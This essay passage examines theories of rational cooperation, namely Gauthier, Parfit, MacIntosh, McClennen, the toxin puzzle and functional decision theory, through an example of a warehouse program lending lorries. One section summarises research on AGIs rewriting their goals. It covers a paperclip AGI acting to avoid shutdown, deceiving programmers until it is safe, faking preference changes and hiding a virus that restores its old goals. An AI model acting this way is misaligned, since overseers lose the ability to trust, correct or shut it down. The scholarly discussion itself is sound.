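Ao and Wu study a commercial version of the unconditional cooperator. In their mathematical model, people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each player chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Before acting, each player sees which kind of AI the other has chosen, but not whether the other person is selfish or a conditional cooperator, who values mutual cooperation for its own sake.

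In the paper's example, a player gets 5 for exploiting a partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without a moral AI, they cooperate only if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate, so everyone defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population. A conditional cooperator who uses a moral AI no longer has to convince anyone of her intentions. Other conditional cooperators see that her AI must cooperate, and they cooperate too.

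Selfish people see it too, and exploit her. According to the paper's formulas, when a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60% of them choose the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then average a material payoff of 1.16, while selfish people average 1.80. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher material payoffs spread over time, so this exploitation shrinks the share of conditional cooperators. When it reaches a quarter, only 40% of them still choose the moral AI. At a sixth, none do, and everyone defects from then on.

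Ao and Wu then relax their assumptions. If each side can see the other's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful to its users, and adoption stops earlier, when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. A small chance that the constraint fails makes the AI more useful, because the user keeps most of the benefit of looking committed and occasionally gets to defect. With a 10% chance of failure, adoption continues until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%, compared with 16.7% when the constraint never fails. Users could therefore prefer a slightly unreliable commitment to a perfect one, which is worrying if developers can choose how reliable to make it.

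The last change allows players to refuse to deal with each other. In one resulting equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types earn 3, so conditional cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so the option to refuse makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This version is closest to Gauthier's theory, because a constrained maximiser also withholds cooperation from agents it expects to defect. The decline in demand in the main model is therefore evidence against unconditional cooperation, but only weak evidence against constrained maximisation. The model is also purely theoretical and includes no data on how quickly human preferences respond to material payoffs. Those preferences may change far more slowly than the software people use.

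### Parfit's robbery

The arguments so far concern whether an agent benefits from becoming a constrained maximiser. Gauthier also claims that once an agent has rationally become one, keeping its agreements is rational even when it would gain by breaking them. He needs this second claim to show that the Foole reasons badly on Friday.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) challenges this view with a robbery. A man threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while and tells the man, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Threats don't work on someone in this state, so the man is powerless. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) argues from this case that making oneself irrational can be the most rational thing to do. Taking the drug was rational, but what Parfit does under its influence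 is not. Likewise, a warehouse program might have a good reason to make itself a constrained maximiser on Sunday but no good reason to send the lorry on Friday.

Gauthier can accept this verdict on the robbery. He claims that if a fully rational agent's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that express them. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. According to Darwall, the claim covers only dispositions to choose according to a principle, and the drug produces random behaviour that follows no principle. The claim also doesn't apply to agents with faulty reasoning. A person prone to wishful thinking may do well to follow a rule that corrects for it, but that doesn't make the rule the true standard of what she should do.

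Parfit's harder case involves threats. A program might make itself disposed to block a road both firms use unless the rival pays it. If the rival can see this disposition, it will probably pay, so acquiring the disposition may be rational. But if the rival refuses, blocking the road would cost both firms money and gain nothing. Parfit thinks that carrying out such a threat is often irrational, and Gauthier denies it. Gauthier's answer is consistent, but it means that his argument supports carrying out ruinous threats as well as keeping promises, so an agent that made itself moral for his reasons might also make itself dangerous.

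Parfit has another objection, which he credits to Shelly Kagan. Gauthier seems to use the standard theory, that rational agents maximise their own utility, to argue that they should adopt constrained maximisation. But the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, constrained maximisation is false as a theory of rational action. If the standard theory is false, an argument based on it doesn't support constrained maximisation.

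Darwall thinks that Gauthier can avoid this trap by starting from dispositions instead of acts. A fully rational person is then someone whose dispositions yield the most utility, and an act is rational if it expresses such a disposition. This account does not rely on a prior theory of rational action. But Darwall finds a "deep tension" in it. If utility is what ultimately matters, it is unclear why we should use it to judge dispositions and not acts. If what matters is how an ideally rational agent would deliberate, it is unclear why utility should define the ideal. Darwall compares this to a familiar problem for people who base morality on good consequences but tell us to follow the best rules even when breaking one would do more good. He would resolve the tension by moving toward Kant and asking which principles rational persons could choose impartially for everyone, which means giving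 up Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from self-interest alone.

Heath doubts that agents need a new disposition to cooperate. In his model, ordinary maximisers deal with each other repeatedly, and each defects only when doing so won't make others less likely to cooperate later. If a single breach would end everyone's cooperation, none of them has a reason to commit one. The model avoids the argument about inherited rationality but leaves out the cases that made Gauthier's theory interesting. Heath notes that such cooperation can't last in a Prisoner's Dilemma that everyone knows will end after a fixed number of rounds.

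For humans, the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier is mostly about how to describe an act that will happen anyway. An honest person who became convinced that honesty was irrational would probably stay honest out of habit. A program would also send the lorry if its code stayed the same. But if the program can reconsider its code on Friday, keeping the rule is a new choice, and the program's only goal is still its own firm's profit. If Parfit is right about the reasons for that choice, the program should delete the rule.

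Darwall also questions whether the program needs to stop being a straightforward maximiser. On the theory Gauthier attacks, the rational act is whatever best satisfies the agent's present preferences, and these can be for anything. An agent could therefore prefer keeping its agreements to anything it would gain by breaking them. If others could detect this preference, they would deal with the agent just as readily, and it would send the lorry on Friday because it most wanted to.

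## The view that an agent should change its preferences, not constrain them

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that self-interested agents have good reason to become agents that keep their agreements with each other. But he holds that a rational act is always the one that best serves the preferences the agent has when it acts, and that no disposition can make it rational to act against them. He concludes that an agent that wants the benefits of cooperation should change its preferences.

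### A brake or a new preference

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of the constrained maximiser in Gauthier's writing. In the first, its disposition is a mechanism, like a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes it cooperate while it would still prefer to defect. In the second, it has acquired a new preference for cooperating with agents that share that preference. Gauthier wants cooperation to be both voluntary and constrained, but it isn't voluntary in the first account, because the agent acts against its own will, and it isn't constrained in the second, because cooperating is what the agent most wants.

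The mechanism also stops benefiting the program before the program has sent its own lorry. Parfit's view already implied that the program should delete its rule on Friday, and MacIntosh argues in *Preference's Progress* (1991) that Gauthier's own standard implies it too. Gauthier judges dispositions by how much they benefit their holder, and once the rival's lorry has left, the disposition to defect benefits the program more. MacIntosh tries several rewordings of Gauthier's principle, including one on which a choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best for the agent overall. He gets the same result each time, since on Friday "overall" covers only what is still to come. A program with an irrevocable disposition would send the lorry, but only because it could no longer do what Gauthier's own standard recommends.

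A program with new preferences has no such reason to go back. On Sunday it still judges by profit, and changing its preferences brings in 2 instead of 1. On Friday it judges by its new preferences, which rank keeping its word above the extra profit, so it sends the lorry. Its tendency to preserve its goals now protects the agreement. The program maximises at both steps, so this theory also avoids Kagan's objection that Gauthier uses one theory of rationality to argue for another.

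One objection is that an agent free to choose its preferences could choose some that are trivially easy to satisfy. The program could make itself delighted whenever its lorry stays in the yard, for example. MacIntosh replies that utility is only a measure of what agents prefer and how strongly, not something they want more of. The program has to judge any new preference by the profit it would bring, and delight in a parked lorry would bring none.

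### Which preferences would work

Suppose the program comes to value the rival's payoff at *w* times its own. If the rival sends its lorry, sending one in return is now worth 2 + 2*w* and withholding it is worth 3, so sending is better when *w* is above ½. The program could instead ignore the rival's payoff but lose *g* whenever it breaks the agreement. This works like a fine that is always imposed, so sending is better when *g* is above 1.

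The table shows what each choice would be worth to a program with various preferences, taking *w* as 1 and *g* as 2.

| What the program prefers | If the rival sends: send / withhold | If the rival withholds: send / withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own profit | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| The rival's profit as much as its own | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Its own profit, minus 2 for any breach | 2 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| Its own profit, minus 2 for a breach against a rival that sends | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

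If the program gives its rival's interests the same weight as its own, it will send its lorry even when it knows the rival will send nothing. A penalty for every breach has the same effect. Either change makes the program cooperate unconditionally, so others can exploit it.

If the program penalises only breaches against a rival that sends, it avoids this problem but faces another when neither side can see the other's choice. If it thinks the rival will send with probability *p*, sending is better only when *p* is above 1/*g*, or one half in the table. MacIntosh gives an example in which two agents each value mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being the victim at 10. If each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, both choices have an expected value of 25, so their preferences don't determine whether they cooperate, even though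 both value mutual cooperation most.

He solves this by making the preference depend on what the partner prefers. His agent wants to cooperate with partners whose leading preferences match its own, and to defect against everyone else, including anyone it knows will defect. In the lorry case, a program could lose 2 by withholding from a rival with matching preferences. It would send its lorry without having to guess what the rival would do, unless it learned that the rival would defect. A program can also adopt this preference before anyone else does, because it will not send a lorry to a rival that still cares only about profit. But it will cheat unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

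The size of the penalty also matters. If an urgent order doubles what the program would gain by keeping its lorry on Friday, a penalty of 1.5 that was large enough on Sunday is too small. A rival therefore needs to know how strongly the program prefers to keep its promise and how much it might come to gain by breaking it.

### Selfish reasons for unselfish concern

MacIntosh distinguishes the reason for acquiring a preference from the preference itself, so the program can still count as moral even though it adopted its new preference in order to make money. Hobbes's subjects keep covenants because they fear a penalty, and they still have that motive when they act. MacIntosh's agents may start from self-interest, but by the time they act, they want to do what the parties agreed for its own sake.

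In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, a paper he submitted to *Ethics* in 2012, MacIntosh compares this to growing up. Small children want food and approval, depend on adults for nearly everything, and can hide very little. Adults give them treats and trust only when they see that the children have come to care about fairness. The children therefore have a selfish reason to acquire unselfish aims, and he thinks they do acquire them. Few people would call an adult's kindness fake because it began this way. A program that needs its rivals' lorries, and whose preferences those rivals can read, is in much the same position as the child.

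Robert Frank's work on conscience offers another human comparison. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asks whether the selfish agent of economic theory would want a conscience. Blushing embarrasses a liar, but being known to blush helps when a deal requires trust. His later book *Passions Within Reason* extends the idea to emotions generally. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that guilt can stop someone from cheating when calculation favours it, and anger can make someone punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Guilt worth more than 1 would have the same effect on a person as the penalty has on the program.

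The article *Emotions as strategic signals* interprets Frank as endorsing a version of constrained maximisation, which would expose him to the objections against Gauthier. Whether those objections apply depends on how guilt affects a person's preferences. If guilt only restrains someone who still prefers to cheat, it is a mechanism of the kind MacIntosh rejects. But if the prospect of guilt changes her overall preference, she is maximising when she stays honest.

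Frank's blushers don't choose their emotions and can't remove them before a tempting deal, whereas MacIntosh's agents change their desires for a reason. MacIntosh considers a pill, a brainwasher and a hypnotist as ways to make the change, but thinks a fully rational agent wouldn't need them. Its desires would change automatically once changing them was useful, just as its beliefs change with new evidence. Human desires rarely work like that. An agent that can edit its own utility function doesn't need its desires to change automatically, because it can change them deliberately, as it could with the pill.

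### The charge of bad faith

Critics may object that dropping an aim because dropping it is useful is a form of bad faith, since an agent that really cared about something would not agree to stop caring about it. MacIntosh replies with an argument against any theory on which a rational agent must always act to advance some aim and must never intend to act against it. Suppose a pill would advance the aim, but only by giving the agent an intention to act against it. Under such a theory, the agent must take the pill because doing so advances the aim, and must not take it because of the intention it produces. MacIntosh concludes that every such theory is inconsistent, so there is no aim that a rational agent must keep in all circumstances.

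Parfit's verdict on the robbery suggests a way out of the contradiction. A defender of fixed aims could likewise say that the agent should take the pill, and that the resulting intention is irrational but useful. The theory would contradict itself only if it also forbade acts that cause irrational intentions, and its defenders needn't accept that prohibition.

MacIntosh's argument has a drawback too, which he accepts. It would equally justify an agent in coming to prefer to carry out a ruinous threat, if having that preference made others more likely to give way.

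### When an AGI would rewrite its goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose broad abilities match or exceed a human's. They begin with a story about an AGI that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers fear it and may turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. The change serves even its original goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is turned off. It later extends its concern to the rest of humanity, who would otherwise also have reason to turn it off, so it no longer wants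 to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

A rational agent should change its preferences if and only if it expects to do better by its current utility function. According to Miller and colleagues, this will usually require that the agent cares how others will treat it and that they can observe at least part of its utility function.

The first condition can hold because others may respond to an agent's goals as well as its behaviour. If they responded only to behaviour, the agent could behave in the new way and keep its old goals. In the paper's example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. Acting differently won't satisfy him, because he can see what you want.

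The second condition excludes an AGI far stronger than everyone around it. Such an AGI gains nothing from being trusted, so it doesn't have this reason to change its preferences. The argument therefore gives people the least protection against the agent they would most need to trust. The argument could still apply to an AGI that changes while it is weak and later becomes powerful, like the one in the story.

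Miller and colleagues use these cases against the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They distinguish a strong version, which says this holds in every environment, from a weak one, which says only that each combination is possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong version. Among powerful neighbours, a more intelligent agent will see more ways to benefit from changing its goals, so its goals will depend partly on its intelligence. A lone AGI, however, could remain brilliant and care only about paperclips, which is consistent with the weak version.

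### Promises, reputation and refusing to change

In the paper's main example, Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AGI promises her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose that Nice is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward would lower its utility by 4. Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI does best by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, which leaves the AGI with nothing. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word would lower its utility by more than 4, Alice can expect the reward and plays Nice. The AGI then ends up with 6 by its old utility function.

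Reputation often makes such promises credible among humans, but Miller and colleagues argue that it would work less well for agents that can change themselves. An AGI that publicly cheated Alice could later edit itself to be trustworthy, prove that it had done so, and win back future partners. It would have less to lose by cheating, so Alice could infer less from its good reputation about what it will do. This applies only if the later edit convinces people, since otherwise the AGI's reputation stays ruined. But if such edits are convincing, Alice can insist on one before she plays Nice.

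An agent that refused would then look suspicious. Miller and colleagues imagine a recognisable spell that compels whoever casts it to tell the truth. Before the spell existed, the lack of such proof revealed nothing about a person's honesty. Once anyone can cast it, declining to do so on a first date or in a criminal trial suggests that they have something to hide. Agents that could show they had changed their preferences might therefore come under pressure to do so, even if nobody could force them.

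That pressure wouldn't necessarily make them honest about everything. In another example, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it is. An AGI that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AGI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest AGI loses 5 on average and a known liar loses only 2. The AGI would do better with a preference against breaking promises than with one against all deception.

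Other useful preferences have little to do with keeping agreements. Suppose two agents must agree how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that would rather get nothing than a share below 80 will probably get 80, because the other prefers 20 to nothing. If both give themselves this preference, both get nothing. A paperclip maximiser might make itself hate green paperclips so that future enemies would try to hurt it by making them, which would increase the total number of paperclips. Self-interest can lead an agent to adopt new preferences, but whether these help anyone else depends on the game it is playing.

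### Faked and hidden changes

An agent that really changes its preferences will sometimes pass up gains that it used to want. A fake change that nobody detected would earn the same trust without that loss. In the paperclip story, the AGI's best option by its original goals was to deceive its programmers until it no longer needed them. It changed sincerely because it thought they would probably catch it cheating. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many AGIs to look for evidence of change that is hard to fake, and to favour utility functions that others can easily verify.

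MacIntosh's proposal gives the program a better reason to send its lorry on Friday, but the rival still has to know on Monday that the program has that reason. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had the same difficulty.

An agent could also change its preferences sincerely but arrange beforehand for the change to be reversed. It might hide a virus near its code that later restores its old utility function. After the change, the agent would no longer want the virus to work, but it might not remember planting it, since its earlier self could also have corrupted its memories. It would therefore have to spend resources searching itself. Its partners would also fear a hidden virus, and both their doubts and the resources needed for the search make changing less worthwhile.

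Even without a virus, a series of voluntary preference changes can go badly. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and each comes to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Both agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks would more than make up for having no paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has now accepted two changes, each good by its preferences at the time, and hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

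To prevent this, the agent could add a clause to its first change that imposes an enormous loss on it for any later change that was bad by its original utility function. But this protects the agent's old goal, not its ally. Miller and colleagues note that allies will trust an agent less if its past utility functions have made its current one easier to change. The thumbtack maximiser would want to know that its partner's new preference for thumbtacks would survive the next edit.

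MacIntosh's agents face a similar problem. He says they have no reason to revert to their old preferences merely because a partner has already cooperated, but they should adopt new ones if that would best serve those they have now. In the lorry case, the program would therefore not return to its old greed once the rival had cooperated, but an offer from a third firm could still lead it to change its preferences again, at the rival's expense. It would accept only if the new preferences served its present concern for keeping faith, so the rival's safety depends heavily on how strong that concern is and exactly what it covers.

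### Change under harsh competition

So far the agents have given up a little of what they wanted in exchange for trust. Miller and colleagues ask how far this could go when many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AGIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. If Bill gives 50% of his concern to not betraying friends and Cindy gives 51%, you would choose Cindy as an ally, other things being equal. Bill then has a reason to raise his share to 52%.

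In the paper's example, each AGI meets a random partner every day and can cooperate reliably only by showing a suitable utility function. The more weight an AGI gives to influencing others, the more resources it gets. Those that give it too little weight die, so the survivors eventually value almost nothing else. The paper suggests that they might converge on nearly the same utility function, but they might not. One preference might work best near a black hole and another between galaxies, or the best strategy might depend on what others do. For example, aggressive agents do well among passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, so both kinds could survive.

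The result depends on extra weight always bringing extra resources. In the lorry case it wouldn't, because a penalty of 2 secures the same cooperation as a penalty of 200 when everyone knows that a breach gains only 1. The race would continue only if partners feared larger temptations, or if the extra weight helped in some other way. The agents could also agree to keep part of their original goals, but each would be tempted to keep less than agreed in a way that only one useful neighbour could see. Since whatever influences others survives, the agents could end up with a talent for threats as easily as a love of fairness.

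MacIntosh, like Miller and colleagues, assumes that an agent that wants only profit must come to want something else before others can rely on it. The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested that rational agents could simply resolve to cooperate and keep that resolution. MacIntosh objects that an agent that still most wants the gain from defecting has no reason to keep the resolution.

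## The view that a rational agent keeps agreements without changing itself

In this objection, MacIntosh assumes that on Friday the program should consider only what it can still gain. Several philosophers hold instead that a rational agent carries out every step of a plan that was worth adopting as a whole, even a step that would be a loss on its own. The program earns 2 instead of 1 by borrowing a lorry on Monday and sending one on Friday, and the plan has to include both steps. If these philosophers are right, a rational program needs neither a fine nor new code to send its lorry.

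A program that always takes the best remaining option has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice looks right but the series serves the agent badly.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a version of this problem with no partner to cheat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, you will be paid by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you may change your mind afterwards.

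You would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. At midnight you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink, which makes it very hard to intend to. You can't plan to form the intention now and drop it later, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. A program that inserted an instruction to drink into its own code would be doing what the hypnotist does, so the puzzle is about what a rational agent can do without such an edit.

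Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so our reasons limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. The warehouse program is in the same position on Monday if it has good reason to intend to send its lorry on Friday but will have no reason to send it when Friday comes.

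The scanner in the story never makes a mistake. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a model that allows for errors, and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%. The model yields a best course of action, but Wapner considers that action irrational, so making the scanner less reliable doesn't remove the puzzle.

An agent that carries out its plans can form the intention, collect the million and be ill for a day, while an agent that will reconsider in the afternoon gets nothing. Defenders of carrying out plans therefore argue that you do have a reason to drink, though they disagree about what it is.

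### Resolute choice

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen describes a resolute agent, which adopts a plan and later does what the plan requires because the plan requires it. This agent resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, except that McClennen holds it never acts against the preferences it has at the time. He separates its preferences about outcomes from its preferences about actions. It still prefers an outcome worth 3 to one worth 2 when it considers the outcomes on their own, but its ranking of actions can depend on the plan they belong to, so on Friday it prefers to send its lorry.

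The program also keeps profit as its only aim, whereas MacIntosh's agents acquire a new one. McClennen suggests that some preferences that vary with context are useful and therefore rational, though most theorists treat such preferences as a mistake.

The program would do best by borrowing the rival's lorry and keeping its own. But McClennen assumes that others can see what kind of agent they are dealing with, so nobody will lend to an agent that intends to do this. The best result the program can get is then 2. He stresses that this is a standard of individual rationality, not group rationality, because each agent cooperates to advance its own interests.

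Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, explains that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it. This is easiest when the agent does both as part of one long-running project. Someone who keeps abandoning projects wastes time and money that their later self also wants. But on Friday the program has already received everything the plan will bring it. It can truthfully say that it would never have had this choice if it weren't resolute, but MacIntosh could reply that this explains how it got the lorry and gives it no reason to send one now.

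### Gauthier's rational cooperators

Gauthier eventually stopped defending constrained maximisation and rejected the theory that rational agents maximise. Hurley traces this change in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected essays. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013) and later work, Gauthier calls it a "dogma" that an individual action is rational only if it maximises. He thinks rational agents aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection isn't Pareto-optimal, so he doesn't accept that an interaction ending in it can be fully rational. On this theory, sending the lorry is rational in itself, so Gauthier no longer needs the disputed principle that acts expressing a rational disposition are themselves rational.

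Pareto-optimality alone can't explain why the program should send its lorry, because exploitation is Pareto-optimal too. If one firm gets 3 and the other 0, the second can't do better unless the first does worse. Gauthier therefore adds the principle of maximin proportionate gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it measures each party's gain from cooperating as a proportion of the most that party could gain if it took all the benefits of cooperation. The rational outcome makes the lowest of these proportions as high as possible.

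Suppose two firms would each get 1 without cooperating, and have four joint plans to choose from.

| Plan | Payoffs | First firm's proportion of its possible gain | Second firm's proportion of its possible gain | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 4, 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 2, 2.5 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| D | 1, 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All four plans are Pareto-optimal, and the principle selects B. In the lorry case it selects the outcome in which both firms send, because an exploited firm gets 0, which is less than it would have got without cooperating.

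According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier doesn't mean to give these agents any motive besides self-interest. But once the rival's lorry has arrived, it is unclear why a self-interested program should aim for this outcome. Doing better together seems to be a reason for the two firms as a pair, not for the program. The program does better with 2 than with 1, but it would do better still with 3.

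Gauthier's last essays suggest a different answer, which Hurley reports is based on a comparison between morality and friendship. A person who acts only for their own benefit can't be a true friend, so they miss the benefits of friendship. In the same way, only people who treat a promise as a reason to act can have the benefits of a moral life. Personal benefit becomes one source of reasons among several. This works well for people who already take part in the practice of promising. A program that pursues only profit would have to start treating its promises as reasons, which is hard to distinguish from the change of preferences MacIntosh recommends.

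### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) keeps the idea that rational agents maximise but changes what they choose between. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into an action. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it, including what copies of the agent do and what other people predict about the agent.

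Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, recommends defecting, because neither twin can affect the other's choice and defecting always pays $1,000 more. Both twins reason this way and get $1,000 each. An agent who follows functional decision theory recognises that the same reasoning will reach the same conclusion in both rooms. She cooperates because the only possible results are then $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

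Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7,336 if they work properly. If both also happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink. Functional decision theory takes account of the shared calculation but not the shared colour.

A good predictor is a little like a twin, because her model of the agent reaches the same decision the agent does. In a case based on Parfit's work, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift if it will pay her 1,000 dollars in town. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that follows causal decision theory wouldn't pay, because once in town it would gain nothing by paying. It knows this in the desert and can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it to die, a loss equivalent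 to 1,000,000 dollars. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, because if its decision procedure led it to refuse in town, the driver would probably have predicted this and left it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents don't need to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

### How accurate the prediction must be

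Suppose the rival sends its lorry only if it predicts that the program will send one too, and that its prediction is correct with probability *a* whatever the program does. If the program sends, it gets 2 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 2*a*. If it withholds, it gets 1 when the prediction is correct and 3 when it is wrong, an average of *a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 − 2*a*. Sending is better when 2*a* is greater than 3 − 2*a*, so when *a* is above 0.75.

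| Accuracy of the prediction (*a*) | Average from sending | Average from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

How accurate the driver must be depends on the payoffs. In the desert, the lift is worth a thousand times what it costs, so paying is better even if the driver's judgment is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

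A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and still favor defection, because the agent's choice cannot change a prediction the rival has already made. Functional decision theory rejects that argument when the prediction comes from a model of the agent's own procedure, because the rival's probability of cooperating then depends on what that procedure decides.

Accurate prediction alone isn't enough, however. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that someone could predict choices without modelling anybody's reasoning, perhaps because Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. The match between prediction and choice would then be more like a match in the calculators' colour than in their sums. If its rival predicted this way, a program that followed functional decision theory would probably withhold its lorry, even if the predictions were 90% accurate.

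The same essay argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that we would write without one. The calculator runs a different function from ours if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function in a different notation if people there use it to mark positive numbers. This difficulty is serious when a person predicts a program, but much less so when two programs are exact copies.

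Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would happen if a function returned something other than what it does. They call this the main drawback of functional decision theory. A function can't return anything else, so the question is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 didn't add up to 7,336. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the usual rules of mathematics can't answer such questions, because under those rules anything follows from a falsehood.

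### When the benefit is already in hand

By Friday the rival's lorry has already left, but under all these theories the program should still take 2 when it could have 3. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left one, she would have put no bomb in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person alive, so your choice can't influence anyone else.

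Functional decision theory recommends the left box, since an agent that takes it will almost always find it empty and save 100 dollars. It recommends this even though you can see the bomb in the box. The essay argues that an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one, and that no plausible theory of rationality can violate this principle.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend similar advice about blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will do 1,000,000 dollars' worth of damage to herself and her victim unless the victim pays 1,000 dollars. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, so an agent that would refuse is rarely blackmailed. If she mistakes such an agent for one that would pay in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, refusing costs it less than 1,000 dollars on average. The agent should then refuse even after the blackmail letter has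 arrived and the damage is about to happen, because an agent whose decision procedure led it to pay would receive more letters.

This reply explains why someone would want to be the kind of agent that refuses, but Schwarz thinks it doesn't show that refusing is rational. Once the letter has arrived, the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and should pay if one dollar would prevent ruin. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises, and he doesn't think comparing results settles the matter. Agents that follow functional decision theory may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer bad choices, but agents that follow causal decision theory do better once they face one. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others, or is too proud to give in to blackmail. This is close to MacIntosh's solution.

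The replies also protect different partners. Suppose the rival lends its lorry to everyone and predicts nothing. According to functional decision theory, the program should keep its own lorry, because nothing the rival does depends on the program's procedure. McClennen's argument doesn't protect this rival either, because he assumed that agents couldn't exploit each other, and here the program can. Gauthier's cooperators would apparently still send their lorry, since Hurley reports that they must not improve their own position by worsening that of others. So Gauthier's revised theory protects a trusting partner best, but a purely self-interested program has the least reason to accept it.

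### Rewriting oneself into such an agent

An agent that reasons case by case may still have good reason to stop doing so. Suppose the program follows causal decision theory, and its rival will read its code on Monday. It has the same reason as Gauthier's and MacIntosh's agents to edit itself on Sunday, and it can do so without changing its view of what rationality is.

As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, causal decision theory recommends such edits for future dilemmas but not for those already under way. If another rival copied the program's code on Saturday and bases its prediction on that copy, Sunday's edit can't change the prediction. The program would turn itself into one that sends lorries to rivals who read its code after the edit but withholds them from the rival with the old copy. That rival can foresee this, so both get 1. A program that had followed functional decision theory all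 along would send lorries in both cases and get 2 with the Saturday rival too.

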